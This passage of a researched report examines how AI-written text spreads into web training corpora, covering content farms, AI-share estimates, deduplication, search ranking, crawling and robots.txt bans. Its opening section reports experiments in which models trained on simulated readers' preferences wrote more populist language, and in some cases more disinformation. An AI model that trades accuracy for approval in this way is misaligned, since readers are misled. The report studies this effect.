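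| Qwen, preferred posts and comments | Biographies | 57.5% | +189% |
| Llama, preferred posts | Biographies | 52.8% | −15% |
| Llama, preferred posts and comments | Biographies | 52.4% | −29% |
| Qwen, preferred posts | Demographic profiles | 52.4% | −12% |
| Qwen, preferred posts and comments | Demographic profiles | 55.7% | +77% |
| Llama, preferred posts | Demographic profiles | 55.1% | −25% |
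| Llama, preferred posts and comments | Demographic profiles | 55.8% | −3% |

Every trained model won more often than it lost, but disinformation increased in only three of the eight cases, so a model could become more popular without becoming less accurate. In the election task, populist language became more common in all eight cases. This suggests that the simulated users consistently rewarded populist language, while accuracy often made no difference to their choices.

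Selection among the posts may not explain the whole increase in Qwen's falsehoods. A choice between two posts can at most double a trait's share in the training examples, which would take disinformation from 1.7% to 3.3%. Qwen reached 4.0% in one version and 4.8% in the other. The counts are small, at about 17 posts in 1,024 before training and 49 after it in the second version, so chance could explain some of the excess. If it doesn't explain all of it, training must have made Qwen produce falsehoods more often than they appeared in its examples. Qwen might, for instance, have learned to include precise figures without learning to check them. In the Price equation, that part of the change would be transmission.

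These results may not fully apply to real readers because the audience was simulated. The simulated readers saw the posts without the articles, so they could not check figures directly, and a language model may be biased towards writing that resembles its own. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

Their one test with people used only Llama's sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to its success rate with simulated customers. But the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6% after training, so the test shows that people liked the trained style but is little evidence of whether they would reward a false claim.

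### Accuracy and tone across the web

The experiments so far concern text that competes for attention, but much AI-written text sits on pages that hardly anyone shares and can still enter a corpus. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how AI-written text has changed the web as a whole.

The researchers drew web addresses from the Internet Archive for 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month, with no more than one from any site. They downloaded the earliest saved copy of each page and kept those in English with at least one paragraph of 100 words or more. The share of newly published sites that Pangram, a commercial detector, classified as AI-written or AI-assisted had reached about 35% by mid-2025. Pew Research Center later found the same share among pages in the July 2026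 crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry any date.

Dolezal and colleagues then checked whether the web differed in months with more AI text.

| Property of the monthly sample | Correlation with the amount of AI text | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
| Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
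| Similarity of style between pages | 0.24 | No |
| Share of factual claims that checkers refuted | −0.19 | No |

The first two results also held in a direct comparison of pages. AI-written pages scored about twice as high for positive tone as other pages and were 33% more similar to one another in meaning. However, that increase in similarity was only from 0.053 to 0.070, on a scale where 1 means that two pages match completely.

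Three quarters of Americans in an accompanying survey believed that AI text exposed them to more false information. The study found no significant result for accuracy, but its test was small, so this doesn't show that they were wrong. Fifty people each checked claims from five pages, with some overlap, and each page supplied at most five claims. If the claims were spread evenly over the period studied, there were at most about 38 a month.

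Suppose 5% of claims on human-written pages were false and AI pages had twice that rate. As the AI share of pages grew from zero to 35%, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.75%. With 38 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate by 3 or 4 percentage points. If the AI share grew steadily, the expected correlation would be only about 0.13, but with 33 months of data it would need to exceed about 0.34 to be significant. The study could therefore easily have missed a doubling of the error rate on AI pages. It still gives some reason to doubt that the web has filled with obvious falsehoods.

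The cheerful tone is most naturally explained as a transmission bias. Dolezal and colleagues sampled pages without regard to how many people had read or shared them, so readers' preferences can't have produced the pattern directly. Publishers may have picked the more cheerful drafts, but chatbots tend to write cheerfully anyway. If catchiness were driving the change, research on rumours would lead us to expect a different tone, since the false rumours that spread best on Twitter provoked surprise and disgust.

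### When popularity reaches a corpus

A claim can be popular on a social network without becoming more common in a training corpus. Common Crawl collects only publicly accessible pages, so sites that require a login are probably underrepresented. Even if a crawler finds a post with 10,000 reposts, the reposts add no new wording, and developers usually remove exact copies. Popularity affects the corpus when it leads people to write new text about the claim or link to it in ways that guide a crawler, or when developers use votes to decide what to include.

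In the clearest case of developers using votes, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma. It treated that score as a rough sign that readers had found a page interesting, educational or just funny. A page can be interesting or funny without being accurate, so this rule let pages into the training data for being catchy.

How much catchiness helped depends on how many pages passed the 3-vote threshold. Suppose a page's chance of getting another vote stays the same however many it already has, and catchy pages average 70% more votes than plain ones. If plain pages average 10 votes and catchy ones 17, then 75% of the plain pages and 84% of the catchy ones reach 3 votes. The catchy pages' advantage shrinks from 70% to 12%, because a page with 3 votes counts as much as one with 3,000. If the averages are 1 and 1.7, then 12.5% of the plain pages and 25% of the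 catchy ones pass, so the advantage grows to 100%. A low threshold does little to favour the biggest hits over moderately popular pages, but it can strongly favour catchy pages when most pages get hardly any votes.

Later corpora that start from whole web crawls rely less directly on votes. The filtering rules that *Olmo 3* lists for web pages don't count votes or shares, though a classifier can still learn from text that people voted for, as GPT-3's did. In 2024, Reddit agreed to license its posts to Google and OpenAI, and such data can include votes. Little is public about whether either company uses those votes to choose or weight posts for training.

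### Corrections in the corpus

A false claim that becomes popular often attracts corrections, which may also enter the corpus. Every false rumour that Vosoughi and colleagues counted had at least one fact-check. A fact-check usually fills its own web page, while the original tweet may be a single sentence. After developers remove duplicates, thousands of retweets could be reduced to one short text, alongside a longer and more careful fact-check.

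Text corpora may favour corrections even more when the fake is an AI-made picture, because they leave out the picture but can include an article that explains why it is fake. They can also include a Community Note if a crawler or a developer collects it. But the caption may survive too, and some captions state the false claim in full.

A fact-checker has to repeat a rumour to debunk it, so a correction adds another copy of the claim to the corpus. Pages that state the claim without a denial may also outnumber the corrections. The effect on a later model depends on whether it learns to connect the claim with its denial.

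Fact-checkers have limited time and good reason to focus on claims that many people have seen, so a catchy falsehood is more likely to be corrected than a dull one. If a chatbot gives a slightly wrong figure for how often to water tomatoes and somebody puts it on a gardening page, few readers will share it and probably nobody will write an article to refute it. The error can then enter a training corpus without a correction.

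## Sheer volume and the removal of duplicates

Even a dull error that nobody reads can become common in a corpus if enough pages repeat it, a crawler finds those pages, and the filters let them through.

Suppose chatbots write 30% of all new pages about tomatoes. If their pages and people's pages are equally likely to survive each step, chatbots will also have written 30% of the new tomato pages in the corpus. The selection term of the Price equation is then zero, because nothing about the pages affected their survival. But volume looks more like selection if we count claims instead of pages, because a claim that a chatbot puts into 200 differently worded pages leaves far more copies than a claim that a gardener makes once.

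### Why publishers produce so many pages

AI-written pages cost very little to produce. In 2024, Jack Brewster, a journalist at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, hired a freelance developer to build a website that automatically wrote and published political disinformation. It took two days, according to The Star's *The quick, cheap, easy process of building an AI-generated disinformation website* (2024). By Brewster's own account, quoted in the AI Incident Database, the site cost $105 and published dozens of articles a day with no further work from him. A reporter at 404 Media spent $365.63 on a similar site about technology, which published 53 articles in one day, including an uncredited rewrite of a story he had published that same day.

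If Brewster's site published 24 articles a day for a year, its set-up cost would come to about 1.2 cents an article. If advertisers paid half a cent per page view, three views would cover that cost, whereas an article by a writer who charges $50 would need 10,000. Ten minutes of fact-checking at $20 an hour would cost about 280 times as much as the article. These prices are illustrative and leave out running costs, but they suggest why an owner who relies on volume would skip the checking.

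Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, describes two ways such sites make money. Some show advertisements to people who arrive from Google Discover, a feed of recommended stories on phones. Others sell links to websites that want to rank higher in search results, and a page that exists only to carry a link doesn't need readers.

Falling income can lead website owners to publish more pages. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of online forums about cybercrime and quick ways to make money, found that many people who ran websites for advertising income complained of declining revenue from 2024 onwards. They turned to language models to produce more pages to make up for earning less from each. Results were mixed, and some still did a lot of the writing themselves to avoid low search rankings.

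NewsGuard keeps a public count of AI content farms, sites that pass for ordinary news sites but publish large amounts of undisclosed AI text with little human oversight. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists 3,749 of them in 16 languages as of 23 June 2026. In March, NewsGuard (2026) counted 3,006 and reported growth of 300 to 500 sites a month. The later count implies growth of only about 220 a month, although the two lists used slightly different criteria. NewsGuard sells this data to advertisers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

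The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach told Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, that he had identified about 15,000 fake AI news sites in French alone. He said fewer than 300 operators had launched over three quarters of the sites on his list.

GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) reports that 232 of these sites reached 23 million people in France in April 2026, nearly 40% of the population. Over 60% of their traffic came from Google. But the researchers chose those 232 from sites that ranked highly on Google Discover or that Microsoft's news portal MSN recommended, so most of the others probably have far fewer readers, though a crawler can still collect their pages.

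### Two estimates of AI text on the web

Content farms are only one source of AI-written pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the broadest estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives, covering January 2019 to August 2026, and estimated how many contained text that a language model had written or edited.

The researchers used two AI detectors and corrected for their errors. They used pages from before 2022 to measure how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing, and collections of known AI text to measure how often the detectors missed AI text. They also weighted the results to match the mix of pages in each crawl.

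| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | about 24% |
| On the most linked-to domains | 11.6% |
| On the least linked-to domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Visokay and colleagues divided domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how important those domains are. The two lowest tiers accounted for about 79% of the growth since December 2021, but they also held about 71% of the pages.

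Those tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Many AI-written pages may therefore come from small businesses describing their services rather than from content farms, but the estimates don't separate the two.

Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in its July 2026 sample. Visokay and colleagues' estimate is higher for the web as a whole and higher still for English, so language can't explain the difference. Both teams also used the same open detector, made by Pangram.

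One difference is that Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged, without correcting for errors. Pew notes that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught about 73% of fully AI-generated texts in tests on English text unlike the detector's training data. If both rates applied to Pew's sample, the 10% of pages flagged would imply a true share of (10 − 1)/(73 − 1), or about 13%.

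Short pages probably explain more of the gap. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excluded about 42% of the archived pages. If Pew's sample had the same share of short pages and the detector flagged none of them, excluding them would raise Pew's estimate from 13% to about 22%.

The two teams also extracted text differently. Pew used the text files that Common Crawl supplies, which Penedo and colleagues found retain too many menus and too much standard wording. Visokay and colleagues used a tool that tries to keep only the main text. A chatbot's article may be harder to detect when the text around it includes a menu written by a person. If Pew's sample included pages that mix English with another language, the figure to compare with Pew's would be about 28% rather than 32.8%. This comparison is rough, but it shows that the two results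 are closer than they look.

Visokay and colleagues' narrow margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, depends on their assumptions. They estimated that the second detector was little better than chance on real web pages, so the result depends mainly on the Pangram detector and how much AI text it misses. For languages other than English, Pangram caught only 36% of the AI text in the available test set. If it catches more than that on real pages, the 17% estimate for pages with no English is too high.

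The 35% that both Pew and Dolezal et al. reported applies only to newer pages. Visokay et al. report that the company Graphite found the AI share of new English-language articles rose sharply, then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026.

AI text's share of the whole web can keep rising even if its share of new articles stays level. Suppose chatbots write 35% of new pages and new pages replace a tenth of the web each year. If the web started with no AI text, the AI share would grow by 3.5 points in the first year and by a little less each year after that. But Visokay and colleagues found that growth was speeding up. This may be because AI text is still spreading quickly on pages that aren't articles, such as shop pages, or because owners are using chatbots to rewrite old pages.

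### How developers find near-copies

Not every extra page adds to a corpus, because developers remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies are harder. A crawl of two billion pages contains about two billion billion possible pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash is a shortcut that avoids this. Penedo and colleagues used it for FineWeb as follows:

1. A program splits each page into shingles, which are all its overlapping runs of five consecutive words. The similarity s of two pages is the number of different shingles they share, divided by the number that appear on either page.
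2. A hash function turns each shingle into an effectively random number. The program keeps only the smallest number for each page.
3. The program repeats this with 112 different hash functions, so each page ends up with 112 numbers.
4. It divides these numbers into 14 bands of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band.

Each shingle on the two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number. The pages get the same smallest number if that shingle appears on both, which has probability s. All eight numbers in a band therefore agree with probability s⁸. The chance that no band agrees is (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, so MinHash catches the pair with probability

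1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that two pages have a matching band is 77% if their similarity is 0.75, 5% if it is 0.5 and 0.1% if it is 0.3. The program groups only pages with a matching band, so it doesn't have to compare every pair.

Modest rewording greatly reduces the similarity between two pages, because each changed word alters up to five shingles. If someone changes a fraction q of the words at random, a shingle stays intact with probability f = (1 − q)⁵. The original and reworded pages then have a similarity of about f/(2 − f), provided they are equal in length and few shingles repeat within a page.

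| Words changed | Similarity | Chance that MinHash catches the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.82 | 97% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.63 | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.42 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.20 | less than 0.01% |

Changes close together leave more shingles intact, so a page with one rewritten paragraph is easier to detect than these figures imply. But a chatbot may change nearly every sentence when it answers the same question again. "Water less often and let the soil dry out" and "let the soil dry before you water again" give the same advice but have no shingle in common.

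### Rewording a claim many times

MinHash therefore puts text that people copy word for word at a disadvantage. If 1,000 websites copy a gardener's answer to a question about tomatoes exactly, deduplication leaves only one copy, but if 1,000 people each get an answer to that question from a chatbot and publish it, most or all of the pages may survive, even if they contain the same mistake.

Slightly reworded pages are more likely to be removed when they belong to a large group than when there are only two. Penedo and colleagues put pages in the same cluster if a chain of matches connected them, then kept one page from each cluster. Suppose 1,000 pages all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another. Each would match about 53 others on average, so nearly all would probably end up in one cluster. At a similarity of 0.3, there would be about 459 matching pairs. Each match can reduce the number of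 clusters by at most one, so at least 541 pages would survive on average. At 0.1, nearly all would survive.

Content farms seeking traffic already reword text in ways that also help it get past MinHash. Manach told Jordaan that some sites use AI to paraphrase journalists' articles so that nobody can accuse them of publishing duplicate content. Others translate articles into French, which leaves almost no five-word runs in common with the original. He also found one supposed journalist who published 500 articles a day, including several versions of the same story, to improve the chances that Google Discover or MSN would recommend one.

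The effect on a corpus depends on how similar chatbots' answers are in meaning. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues studied requests with many good answers. For one, they had 25 language models each write 50 metaphors about time. The answers fell into two main groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Different models often gave similar answers to other requests too, so using several companies' chatbots may add less variety than expected.

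Suppose 100 gardeners each write a page about yellow leaves, and 60 blame overwatering while 40 blame poor soil. Another 100 people each publish a chatbot answer, and all of these answers give overwatering as the cause, but in different words. If every page survives deduplication, the share of pages that give overwatering as the cause rises from 60% to 80%. Whether this makes the corpus more or less accurate depends on whether the chatbots are right, which MinHash does not check because it compares only wording.

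### Removing pages that mean the same thing

Semantic deduplication tries to catch reworded copies by comparing meanings. In *SemDeDup* (2023), Amro Abbas and colleagues used a neural network to turn each item in a dataset into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They grouped similar embeddings into clusters so they only had to compare items within the same cluster. When items in a cluster were more similar than a chosen threshold, they kept one and removed the others. They could remove half of a large collection of captioned images with little loss in the performance of models trained on the rest.

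For the tomato pages, this could reduce 100 versions of a chatbot's answer to a few. But it could also remove the pages of 60 gardeners who reached the same conclusion independently. A claim that many people have checked for themselves would then count no more than one that a single chatbot made up. The method can't distinguish independent agreement from repetition, because both produce pages with similar meanings.

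Semantic deduplication may also remove corrections. A page that says overwatering causes yellow leaves and a page that denies it are about mostly the same thing, so their embeddings may be close together. With a loose threshold, a developer might remove the denial and keep the false claim. A strict threshold makes this less likely but lets more reworded copies through. Semantic deduplication also takes more compute than MinHash, because a neural network has to process every page.

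The deduplication steps that Penedo and colleagues describe for FineWeb and the three rounds in *Olmo 3* all compare wording rather than meaning. Semantic deduplication might also have little effect on much of the AI text on the web, because the AI-written pages that Dolezal and colleagues compared had little in common on average. Most pages cover different subjects, so the method would mainly affect sets of answers to the same question.

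### Pages that stay online for years

A page can also gain extra copies by staying online, because Common Crawl may collect the same unchanged page repeatedly. Developers have to decide whether to look for duplicates within each crawl or across all of them.

Penedo and colleagues were left with 4 trillion tokens when they removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, and 20 trillion when they removed them only within each crawl. Much of the difference came from pages that Common Crawl had collected repeatedly. Keeping only one version from each web address cut the 20 trillion tokens by 71.5%.

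They also trained models on the version with one page per address. These models did worse on benchmarks than models trained on the separately cleaned crawls, so the researchers kept the repeated pages. They suspected that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm.

As a result, a page in FineWeb can appear once for every crawl that includes it. Suppose Common Crawl collects a page in half of its monthly crawls. An unchanged gardening page that stays up for five years would appear about 30 times, and a content farm's page that disappears after six months about three times. A training set made from a random tenth of the corpus would then contain three copies of the gardening page on average, but might contain none of the farm's page.

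Counting crawls separately therefore favours older pages, many of which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Some content farms don't last long. Waugh reports that operators often move to new web addresses once exposed. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, report that Brown Brothers Media, which ran a large group of AI-powered sites, halted publication in September 2026 after an investigation by the news site Futurism. But pages can stay online after a company stops publishing, and copies in earlier crawls remain available to developers. A small business may also leave its AI-written pages up for years.

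How long a page lasts is weak evidence of whether it is true. An outdated gardening page can gain another copy every month because its owner keeps paying for the site without correcting the page.

*Olmo 3* instead removed duplicates across crawls, so the five-year-old page appears once, as does each differently worded page from a farm. If the farm publishes 100 versions of a competing claim, they outnumber the old page by 100 to one. Under FineWeb's rule, those versions would appear about 300 times and the old page 30 times, a ratio of only about ten to one.

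## Which pages search engines rank and crawlers collect

Developers can only filter and deduplicate pages that a crawler has collected. Search engines influence which pages exist and which ones crawlers find, although they don't choose pages for Common Crawl. Readers who find a gardening page through a search may link to it or quote it on a forum, and a crawler can follow the links. These readers also see the page's advertisements, which gives its owner a reason to keep paying for the site and publish similar pages.

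A low ranking is more likely to make an expensive page lose money than a cheap one. At the half a cent per view assumed earlier, a page that gets only 100 views because of its low ranking earns 50 cents. A content farm's 1.2-cent article still makes a profit, while an article by a writer who charges $50 loses $49.50.

### AI-written pages in search results

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a rule against scaled content abuse, the practice of generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. The rule applies whether people or programs write the pages, and site owners may use AI if their pages add value. Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reports that this and other changes cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, according to Google's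 own measurements.

When a site violates Google's spam policies, Google may rank it lower or leave it out of search results. In the current policies, Google tells owners to exclude such pages from Search but doesn't tell them to delete the pages. A page can therefore disappear from Google but stay online, where Common Crawl can still collect it.

For *AI-Generated Content Does Not Perform In Search*, the marketing agency Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Surfer's AI detector classified 14% of the articles as mostly AI-written, but only 7% of the articles ranked first. When a search term returned both kinds of article, the human-written ones tended to rank higher.

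According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), the AI detector Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite generated with GPT-4o. If those rates held for the search results, the true shares of AI-written articles would be about 10% overall and 3% in first place. The detector's errors therefore don't explain why AI-written articles were rarer at the top.

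Graphite also estimates that new AI-written articles now outnumber new human-written ones. Search results include articles from before ChatGPT, which have had years to attract links. A search engine that favoured well-linked pages and ignored authorship would therefore show a lower AI share than the share among new articles, so the lower share in Google's results doesn't show that Google removes most AI-written articles.

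*Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) reports a different result for Bing. The researchers used the titles of how-to articles as search queries and classified each website by running a detector on at least 15 of its pages. About 10% of the sites in the top 20 results consisted mainly of AI-written text, compared with 4.3% of a random sample of sites from Common Crawl. They found no significant sign that Bing ranked these sites lower.

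The samples in that comparison covered different periods, so the higher share in Bing's results may not mean that Bing favours AI-written sites. The Common Crawl sample went back to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. In *DeGenTWeb*, a larger follow-up, He and Govindan (2026) found that AI text dominated 13.6% of the sites in Bing's 2025 results and 7.3% of Common Crawl sites from 2020 to 2026. They attribute the gap mainly to the dates. Among Common Crawl sites that first appeared in the first half of 2025, the share was 25%. These figures don't show whether Bing helps or hinders AI-written sites, because the sites aren't matched by age.

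The follow-up also compared rankings within the top 20 and found a median position of 12 for AI-dominated sites and 11 for the others. This is weak evidence about the whole ranking process, because an engine that excluded nine in ten AI-written sites and ranked the rest normally would show no penalty within the top 20. To detect such exclusion, researchers would need to know which pages the engine could have shown for each query.

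For 63.5% of the queries, at least one of the top 20 results was an AI-dominated site. The true share is probably higher, because the detector misses text from newer models. It flagged none of the 67 sites that the researchers generated with a commercial website builder in September 2026.

Some of the AI-dominated sites in the results had taken over old web addresses. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. Links to the old site may still point to the address, so the new text can benefit from the old site's reputation. Google's policies forbid buying an expired address mainly to manipulate rankings in this way.

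### A learned preference for machine-written text

Some search systems use a neural retriever, a model that turns queries and passages into embeddings and ranks passages by how well their embeddings match the query's. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that such retrievers tended to rank passages written by language models above human-written passages with the same meaning, a tendency they called source bias.

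Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with four retrievers, all trained on MS MARCO, a widely used dataset of search queries paired with passages that answer them. To find out where the result came from, they also tested retrievers that had not yet been trained on MS MARCO.

Before training on MS MARCO, the retriever Contriever favoured human writing. On a dataset of scientific claims, it ranked the right human-written passage first for 27.7% of queries and a machine-written version first for 22.7%. After training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other retrievers began with different preferences, but all those Xion and Nejdl trained on MS MARCO ended up favouring machine-written text.

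*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern more widely. The study tested five retrievers, all trained on relevance judgements, on 14 datasets. All 70 pairings of retriever and dataset favoured machine-written passages, 61 of them significantly. Eight other retrievers, with different training, gave mixed results. Lengthening the machine-written passages didn't reverse the bias.

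One proposed explanation for why retrievers favour machine-written text is that relevant passages in MS MARCO differ from the others in style as well as meaning. They tend to be easier for a language model to predict and to use slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to score passages higher for this style will therefore also score machine-written text higher, even though nobody labelled any text by its author.

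Researchers disagree about how much of the bias predictability explains. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argued that retrievers score predictable, low-perplexity passages too highly. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity using the trained retrievers and found that it matched relevance hardly better than chance. Huang and colleagues found that retrievers scored predictable passages higher, but the correlations were tiny, between −0.033 and −0.021. Predictability alone probably explains little of the bias, and retrievers may be responding to several features of style at once.

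This bias would be selection for style with meaning held constant. It could help a fluent wrong answer about tomatoes outrank a clumsy right one on the web, where pages also differ in meaning. But neither team tested a commercial search engine. Google and Bing can also consider links and a site's history, which may be why Graphite found that AI-written articles rank lower on Google even though retrievers favour them in laboratory tests.

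### Harmonic centrality

Common Crawl can't fetch every page, so it has to decide which hosts to visit and how many pages to take from each. A host is a single site address, such as forum.example.org. Common Crawl bases these decisions mainly on harmonic centrality, which measures how easily one can reach a host by following links from other hosts:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from host y to host x. The sum runs over all hosts other than x, and hosts with no path to x add zero.

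Suppose 10 hosts link directly to a gardening forum, 100 more are two links away and 1,000 more are three links away. The forum's centrality is 10/1 + 100/2 + 1,000/3, or about 393. If a content farm has 50 sites that all link to one another but get no links from outside, each site has a centrality of only 49.

Now suppose the forum links to one of the farm's sites. The forum is one link away from that site, and every host that leads to the forum is one link further from the site than from the forum. The new link adds 1 + 10/2 + 100/3 + 1,000/4, or about 289, to the site's centrality, bringing it to 338. One link from a well-connected host can raise a site's centrality more than dozens of links from obscure hosts.

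The formula doesn't depend on why somebody made a link. He and Govindan found 32 nearly identical AI-written sites that all linked to sites in a paid link network. Unless Common Crawl discounts such links, they can raise the harmonic centrality of the sites that buy them.

Even so, centrality probably keeps some AI text out of the archive. Visokay and colleagues found AI text less than half as often on the most linked-to domains as on the least linked-to. They used PageRank rather than harmonic centrality, but both measures rank well-connected sites higher.

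### Does centrality find good pages?

In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), Malte Ostendorff of the Common Crawl Foundation tested how well centrality identifies useful training data. Ten classifiers scored about 3 million pages from a crawl in early 2024. Six predict a page's usefulness for pretraining, and four score its topic.

He then simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the pages. Depending on the classifier, a crawler that visited the most central hosts first found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as one that visited hosts in random order. A crawler that already knew how good each host was would have found 4 to 8 times as many. Starting with central hosts also roughly halved the number of top-level domains (address endings such as .uk or .org) among the pages collected.

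Ostendorff also compared the share of each host's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched with the share of those fetched pages that passed a quality filter. Across more than 5.6 million hosts, the rank correlation was −0.08, where 0 means no consistent relationship. Five other crawls from 2021 to 2024 gave correlations between −0.06 and −0.15.

Ostendorff estimates that the 2024 crawl missed about 58 million good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already knew. A disproportionate share came from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones. He doesn't consider the mismatch a fault, since Common Crawl set out to build a broad sample of the web for many uses.

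"Good" here means only that a classifier gives a page a high score, and different classifiers' scores don't always agree. The median score from one classifier, DCLM, was 0.29 for non-English hosts and 0.0005 for English hosts. Centrality also varies with language. It correlated slightly negatively with DCLM scores across all hosts, but slightly positively among English hosts.

These results suggest that centrality selects text by its host's position in the link network, regardless of content. If two hosts have the same links, centrality doesn't lead Common Crawl to fetch more pages from the one with more accurate advice. A trait becomes more common at this step only if it correlates with being on a well-linked host. Human authorship apparently does, but nobody has measured whether accuracy does.

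### Letting a classifier steer the crawler

A crawler could instead use what it reads to decide where to go next. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Craw4LLM*, simulated this on a stored collection of 900 million English web pages:

1. The crawler starts from 10,000 randomly chosen pages and finds the pages they link to.
2. The DCLM classifier scores each of those pages for its value as training data.
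3. The crawler keeps the 10,000 highest-scoring pages and follows their links.
4. It repeats the process until it has kept 20 million pages.

This works because pages that score well on the classifier tend to link to other high-scoring pages. The researchers compared this crawler with others that chose pages at random or started with those that had the most incoming links. They trained a small language model on each crawl's pages and tested it on benchmarks. As an upper limit, they also trained a model on a sample from the best-scoring tenth of the whole collection.

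| How the crawler chose pages | Pages it collected, in millions | Model's score, as a share of the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links first | 20 | 69.5% |
| Random | 20 | 78.1% |
| Most incoming links first, then the better half by classifier score | 40 | 83.3% |
| Random, then the better half by classifier score | 40 | 87.7% |
| Steered by the classifier | 20 | 95.3% |

Following the most-linked pages gave worse results than choosing pages at random. The classifier-steered crawler had the best overall score, but both 40-million-page crawls beat it on reading comprehension. Yu and colleagues did not test their method on the live web. They also used only English pages, so DCLM's odd tendency to favour other languages couldn't affect the result.

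Scoring every page is resource-intensive, so Ostendorff proposes that the crawler score three pages from each host and then collect more from the hosts with the best samples. In his simulations, this found up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as taking the same small number of pages from every host. It works because roughly half the variation in scores is between hosts, so a few pages from a host help predict how the rest will score.

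Either method would make crawling depend partly on the traits of the text itself. If a classifier gave higher scores to polished explanations, the crawler would fetch more pages from hosts full of them, whether or not the explanations were right. Developers already apply such classifiers after the crawl, when they can only discard pages. A crawler that used the same scores would collect more of the pages the classifier favours.

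The difference could be large for content farms. He and Govindan found 18 AI-written sites that shared an advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts between them. A crawler that took 100 pages from every host would collect 1,800 of those posts. If a crawler instead sampled three pages from each site and gave them high scores, it might collect all 290,000, about 160 times as many. If it gave them low scores, it might collect almost none. The result would depend on how the classifier scores AI-written prose, which does not affect centrality.

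Ostendorff warns that his method could also reduce the share of languages, regions and types of content that classifiers score badly. He suggests reserving part of the crawl for wider exploration, but hasn't tested whether that would be enough to prevent this.

### Sites that refuse AI crawlers

A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the request, but *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) cites evidence that the major AI crawlers whose operators promise to obey it generally do.

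One study compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60% of the reputable ones banned at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

| Sites that banned the crawler completely | September 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable sites, any AI crawler | 23% | nearly 60% |
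| Misinformation sites, any AI crawler | 4.6% | 9.2% |
| Reputable sites, Common Crawl's crawler | 4.8% | 48.3% |
| Misinformation sites, Common Crawl's crawler | 1.0% | 3.1% |

Bans on Common Crawl matter most for corpora built from its archive. Suppose reputable sites supply 80 of every 100 news pages and misinformation sites supply the other 20. If the bans in May 2025 removed 48% of the reputable pages and 3% of the misinformation pages, about 42 reputable pages and 19 misinformation pages would remain, and the misinformation sites' share would rise from 20% to about 32%.

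The effect on accuracy would be smaller, because reputable sites make mistakes and misinformation sites publish some true statements. With invented error rates of 2% for claims on reputable sites and 30% for those on misinformation sites, the overall error rate would rise from 7.6% to about 11%, assuming that sites in both groups have equally many pages. Most of the web is neither kind of news site, so the change in a whole corpus would be smaller still.

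Common Crawl's older archives also remain available, so a developer can use a newspaper's articles from 2020 even if the newspaper banned the crawler in 2024. Such bans mainly reduce the coverage of recent events available for training.

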